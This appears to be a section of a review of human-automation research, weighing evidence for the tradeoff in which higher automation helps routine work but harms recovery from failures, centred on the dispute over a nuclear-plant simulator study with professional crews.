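One entry in the workload column looks wrong. The analysts gave the target-clearing experiment a tau of +0.80, which means that workload rose with the level of automation. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports in its abstract that workload was lower when the computer did the selecting. The computer selected alone at levels 8, 9 and 10. If workload was lower at those three levels than at the other seven, and did not otherwise vary, tau would be −0.68.

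Differences among the other levels alone could not turn this into +0.80. Ten levels make 45 pairs, and 21 of them match one of the top three levels with one of the lower seven. If workload was never higher at the more automated level in those 21 pairs, at most 24 pairs can count towards a positive tau, which then can't exceed √(24/45), or 0.73. For +0.80 to be right, people must have found at least one of the top three levels significantly more work than some level at which they did at least part of the selecting. The abstract might describe an average that hides such exceptions, but +0.80 would require workload to rise along most of the scale.

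A reversed sign is the simpler explanation. If an analyst ranked low workload as better, just as fast or accurate performance ranks as better, tau would be positive when workload fell. Kaber and Endsley, describing what seems to be the same experiment, also attribute the better comprehension at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 to people having less to do. The workload scores for each level would show whether the sign was reversed.

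If the sign is wrong, correcting it changes the average tau for workload from −0.24 to −0.38 and lowers the one-tailed p-value from 0.11 to about 0.02. This one entry therefore determines whether the pooled analysis supports the claim that more automation means less work.

The same experiment is also hard to fit into the ranking of degrees of automation. The analysts' method cannot rank a higher level of automation at an earlier stage against a lower level at a later stage, and they say that none of their 18 experiments made this comparison. But Batch Processing and Shared Control differ in just this way. Under Shared Control, the computer helps to generate options but returns part of the implementing to the person, so which of the two is more automated depends on how much weight each function gets.

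### Does lost awareness explain the cost?

Wickens and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect as a causal chain in which more automation reduces situation awareness, and this loss then harms performance after a failure. The pooled analysis supports this only indirectly. The analysts point out that two of the experiments with the strongest tradeoffs also had large losses of awareness. However, the largest tradeoff in their table is from the sleep-loss experiment, which scored +1 for routine performance, −1 for return to manual control and zero for situation awareness.

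Differences between measures may explain some of the zeros. A later review of 243 studies found a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT and 64% for a method that asks questions while people can still see their displays. An experiment with a less sensitive measure could miss a real loss of awareness.

More research has tested the second link in the chain, that people who know more about the situation tend to perform better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies and 265 effect sizes, reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An earlier analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers also found associations of about medium size.

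But these analyses cover task performance in general. A person who understands a working system may still be slow when it stops, as students using Automated Decision Making were in the target-clearing experiment. An association can also arise because skilled people both know more and perform better. Task type had the strongest association of the factors that the 2026 analysis relates to situation awareness. This may help explain why automation harmed comprehension when people chose routes and improved it when they cleared targets.

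### Later pooled analyses

No later meta-analysis seems to have repeated the comparison of degrees of automation using actual effect sizes. Vasta and Biondi cover only partially automated driving, which is a single degree. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Those results concern when to hand a task over, so they don't show how much of the task to automate.

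A single experiment can test the tradeoff directly by varying both the degree of automation and whether it fails. If the lumberjack claim is right, the two should interact, so that the advantage of a higher degree shrinks or reverses when the automation fails. In one later experiment of this kind, everyone used three degrees of automation, and the automation failed for only one of two groups. Performance differed with the degree of automation and with its reliability, but the experimenter found no interaction. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because detecting an interaction usually takes a much larger sample than detecting a simple difference between groups.

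## Simulator studies with professional operators and the dispute over null results

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack tradeoff comes from students who had just learned a task. Only four of the 18 experiments in the pooled analysis tested anyone else. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the tradeoff applies to professionals doing complex work. Their main evidence is an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators handled a fault about equally well regardless of how much automation they had, and scored higher on situation awareness with more automation. Critics say the experiment did not properly test the tradeoff.

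### A stuck valve in a simulated nuclear plant

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant rather than a single task. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures, fixed lists of steps such as opening a valve and checking that it has closed again. Every crew worked at four degrees of automation, starting from manual.

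Each scenario had three phases. In the first, the crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, which prevented the conditions required for the automation's next step. The crew was supposed to shut a separate block valve. In the second phase, a disturbance elsewhere, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into use, and the crew had to shut the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. In the third, the reactor shut down automatically and the stuck valve caused problems again.

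There were four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, and the experimenters assigned them to the degrees of automation at random.

Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly among the four degrees, but three other measures did change. The F statistics in the table come from *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides that dates the experiment to 2002.

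| Measure | As automation increased | F(3, 63) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worsened | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worsened | 5.12 | 0.20 |

The last column is 3F/(3F + 63), the share of the variation that automation accounts for after setting aside stable differences between people. Jamieson and Skraaning's figure of 0.30 for awareness comes from a test for a straight-line trend (p = 0.01). The general test, which produced the figures for the ratings, gives 0.11 for awareness and is borderline significant (p = 0.05). The operators' complaints therefore followed the degree of automation more closely than their awareness did.

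The 63 in these tests also implies that the researchers counted about 22 operators separately, even though crew members went through the events together. If crewmates tended to give similar answers, all three results are less certain than they look.

### How much do the other studies show?

Jamieson and Skraaning also collected results from other studies that did not use students. The table gives the main columns of their list, which uses the same rank correlation (tau) as the pooled analysis. A dash means there is no entry.

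| Study | Routine performance | Return to manual | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, drone routing | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, futuristic military task | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, airline pilots in icing | +1 | – | – | – |
| Earlier nuclear procedure experiment | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
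| Stuck-valve experiment | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

If the tradeoff held, the figures would be positive for routine performance and negative in the other columns. Only two of the 16 entries fit this pattern. But only two studies have an entry for recovery, and the claim that matters most for safety is that people recover worse after using more automation.

One of these is the controller study, whose zeros are doubtful for the reasons given earlier. Endsley adds that the study did not measure situation awareness, although the table lists a zero for it.

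The other is an earlier procedure experiment on a French simulator, also from 2002. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014), but the degree of automation had no significant effect on performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as licensed operators in their slides' table of studies, but as mostly engineers on another slide. The participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. The published statistics imply that there were only six of them. The list therefore contains almost no usable evidence about how professionals recover.

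The stuck-valve experiment's zero for routine performance is also puzzling, because Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the 2020 paper that the study did not measure routine performance. The zero may refer to how crews handled the valve fault.

The two military studies are very small. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) tested six military personnel working outside their speciality. According to Endsley, they tended to be slower with more automation when it was unreliable, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.16). Cummings and Mitchell (2007) tested three active-duty personnel at each level of automation, and their expertise partly matched the task. Performance tended to be worse with automation that acted unless the person objected, particularly when a lot of replanning was necessary (p = 0.07).

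Endsley says that these trends generally support the lumberjack tradeoff. Jamieson and Skraaning object to treating nonsignificant trends as effects. They are right that such small studies can't establish the tradeoff, but the studies are also too small to count as evidence against it.

In another Norwegian study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators supported it when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, using performance data, video, interviews and the judgement of an expert who pressed a button when a crew seemed lost. They identified 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the decline they expected had not occurred. This is weak evidence that automation did no harm, because no group ran the start-up by hand for comparison. Operators could have been somewhat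 slower throughout without any episode that an expert would identify as out of the loop.

Ranking real plants by degree of automation is also hard. In a 1998 experiment, experts sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm this from records of what the automatic devices had done, for example by counting automatic actions and subtracting the manual ones that replaced them. Different formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. They also cite a report in which the American aviation regulator found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that have no single order.

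This is a problem for the lumberjack tradeoff as a guide to design, because designers can't use it to choose between two systems unless they can tell which is more automated. But this problem doesn't show that operators are safe from the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in the valve rather than the procedure system. They would have expected the experimenters to withdraw the system suddenly or have it suggest a wrong step. A fault-management aid that keeps working might well improve how people handle a fault.

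Skraaning and Jamieson reply in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that this definition of failure is too narrow. They describe aviation incidents in which the automation worked as designed but received bad information from another part of the aircraft. They also think that counting every surprise as a failure is too broad, and they propose three categories. The examples in the table use the tank from the start of the report.

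| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation stops working | The controller loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as designed, but something it depends on does not | A broken sensor shows a full tank, so the controller shuts the inlet |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it | The controller changes mode without showing it |

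Endsley disagrees with Jamieson and Skraaning about most of the experiment, but accepts that a stuck valve is representative of many real automation failures. Researchers have rarely tested failures of this kind. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 failure events from experiments on automated driving and found that only two were systemic.

The stuck valve seems a fair test of the out-of-the-loop problem, which includes missing a fault in the system that the automation runs. Wickens's own tracking experiments with Kessel tested this kind of fault. But the lumberjack claim that Wickens and colleagues defend is about losing the automation's help or getting wrong help from it, which the valve experiment did not test.

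The valve fault may also have been unusually easy to notice with more automation. The procedure could not continue past the stuck valve, so the halt signaled a problem. If the screen showed the halt clearly, the design was consistent with Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. The fault would have been harder to notice if the system had carried on and reported the test as complete.

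Loft and Endsley both point out that the new categories don't predict how people will respond. An operator might react the same way to a controller that has stopped working and one that is acting on false information, or might take much longer to suspect the second because it still appears to be working. Skraaning and Jamieson agree that this needs testing.

### Only half of the tradeoff

Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether automation improved performance in normal operation but worsened it when something went wrong.

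The lack of a routine performance measure limits what the experiment can show about the tradeoff as a whole. Comparing four degrees of automation during a fault should still show whether more automation leaves people worse at handling it, regardless of what happened beforehand. The missing measure matters more for interpreting a null result. If the procedure system barely changed how crews did their routine work, there would be little reason to expect it to change how they handled a fault. A clear routine benefit would have shown that the four versions differed enough to affect the crews' work.

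### Knowing what matters and knowing what is happening

The experimenters measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters had been, on a scale from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Plant experts had judged the same parameters in advance, and the experimenters scored each answer only as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts.

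Wickens and colleagues argue that such a score partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A SAGAT question would test knowledge of the position itself. Endsley adds that operators answered at the end, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong, so an operator could score well after a long period of confusion.

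General knowledge alone doesn't easily explain the result, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation. Someone who knows the plant well should score well at every degree, which would make differences harder to detect but wouldn't make scores rise with automation. The timing is a more serious problem. If a crew with little automation takes 20 minutes to understand the fault and a crew with more takes 40, both could get full marks as long as they understand it by the end.

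Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to recall one isolated event. Experienced operators also update their understanding as they work. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to avoid freezing the simulation, which can disrupt a crew's work.

They developed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure, which recorded whether operators looked at the information that mattered. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores correlated with a freeze-and-ask measure at −0.52 and −0.53. The negative signs may mean that the two scales run in opposite directions. These correlations are for the eye-tracking measure, not the questionnaire that replaced it. Endsley calls the questionnaire unvalidated, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) posted the study's scales and instruments online, so other researchers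 can try them alongside SAGAT.

Endsley also doubts the awareness result because the confidence intervals for the four degrees of automation overlap. Jamieson and Skraaning rightly reject this argument. When the same operators work in every condition, the intervals include differences between operators, which the statistical test removes. If every operator scored slightly higher with more automation, the improvement could be very reliable even if the intervals overlapped almost completely.

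Even a real improvement in awareness would not refute the out-of-the-loop problem, because good awareness did not guarantee a good recovery in the target-clearing experiment. Endsley adds that automation can free people to take in more information, at least until another task competes for their attention. She thinks the nuclear crews had no competing task. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the crews were handling several developing problems at once.

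### Operators felt out of the loop

The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues say that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight because they conflicted with their argument. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the lumberjack claim concerns performance, workload and awareness, not how operators feel. They also suggest that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation.

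The nuclear operators felt worse but performed about as well. Self-ratings have also been a poor guide to performance elsewhere in this research, but in the opposite direction, with air traffic controllers and supervisors of automated cars failing to notice that they were doing worse.

One explanation is that the operators noticed the difficulty and worked harder to overcome it, as the tired students in the life-support experiment seem to have done. Their workload did not rise significantly, so the results don't support this explanation, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest increase. Loft suggests that the ratings reflect experts' knowledge that one more demand could have been too much for them. If so, a harder scenario might have produced the decline in performance that the experiment did not find.

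### What eight crews can and cannot show

A nonsignificant result means that the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. In an invented example, eight crews take an average of five seconds longer to shut the block valve with high automation than with low, and the difference has a standard deviation of 20 seconds across crews. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 seconds faster to 22 seconds slower with high automation. The result is far from significant, but it doesn't rule out a delay that would matter in an emergency.

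In the same example, the true delay would have to be about 23 seconds for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is why Wickens and colleagues, as well as Endsley, complain that the study had too few crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning defend their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They consider it bad practice to calculate an experiment's statistical power from its own results, and many statisticians would agree. They also concede that power may have been low for response time and task performance, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. In this larger analysis, whose power they put at 0.94, they found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

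The larger analysis is better evidence than the data from the original eight crews, but how reassuring it is depends on the effect size used to calculate its power of 0.94. An experiment can be almost certain to detect a 30-second delay and still be likely to miss a 10-second one. A confidence interval for the delay, in seconds, would be more useful to a plant designer than the power or the p-value.

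Endsley also argues that crews who had met one stuck valve would expect trouble in the remaining scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that they randomised the order and that the solution was far from obvious, since some crews never found it. Randomising keeps practice from systematically favouring one degree of automation, but practice still adds variation, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Randomising also can't make the fourth fault in an experiment as surprising as a real fault after years of trouble-free operation.

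Loft recommends Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the invented example, the average delay was five seconds with a standard error of about seven. Using a normal curve with that spread, one can compare "no delay" with "a delay of 20 seconds":

exp(−5²/100) / exp(−(5 − 20)²/100) = e² ≈ 7.4

The data are about seven times as likely if there is no delay as if there is a 20-second delay, which is moderate evidence for no delay on the scale that Loft cites. But if the alternative is a ten-second delay, the observed five-second delay is exactly halfway between the two hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the data favour neither. How strongly the nonsignificant result supports no delay therefore depends on the size of the delay it is compared with.

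Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the answer depends on subjective assumptions made beforehand. The example shows that it does, but this is useful here because supporters of the lumberjack tradeoff would have to state how large a performance loss they expect. The pooled analysis used ranks, so it provides no such figure.

The two sides also disagree about what would refute the tradeoff. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a prediction that should hold in any realistic setting. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, while other conditions determine whether they occur. On her reading, a few null results are only weak evidence against it. Her position is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test unless its supporters say in advance which conditions should produce these problems.

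Endsley also cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents compiled by Gawron, and classifies 58% of them as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These cases show that experienced pilots can lose track of automated aircraft. But the list contains only accidents and incidents that involved automation, so it can't show how often the same pilots would have lost track when flying by hand, or whether more automation made this more likely.

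### Tests since 2020

No experiment published since 2020 seems to have settled the dispute by having professionals work at several degrees of automation and then removing the automation.

Some studies are partly relevant. Chemical Processing, a trade publication, reports a study in which plant operators each handled four simulated failures of a refrigeration compressor. Alarm design and automation both affected how much work the operators felt they had. The operators knew in advance that a valve would also fail, though not how, so the study was a poor test of whether they would notice an unexpected fault.

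Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, used procedures like those in the valve experiment but studied workload and trust instead of recovery. Another experiment compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures for nuclear plants. More automation was associated with good performance and lower workload, but also lower situation awareness, the opposite of the valve experiment's result.

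Skraaning's group has since set up a smaller laboratory to study systemic failures. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024) describes experiments in which operators work alone on a simulated small reactor, using its built-in automation. The failures include automatic systems that work against each other. The researchers want to know whether such failures harm performance and, if so, what would help operators cope. Testing individuals makes it easier to collect enough data than testing whole crews, but it leaves out colleagues who might notice what an operator misses.
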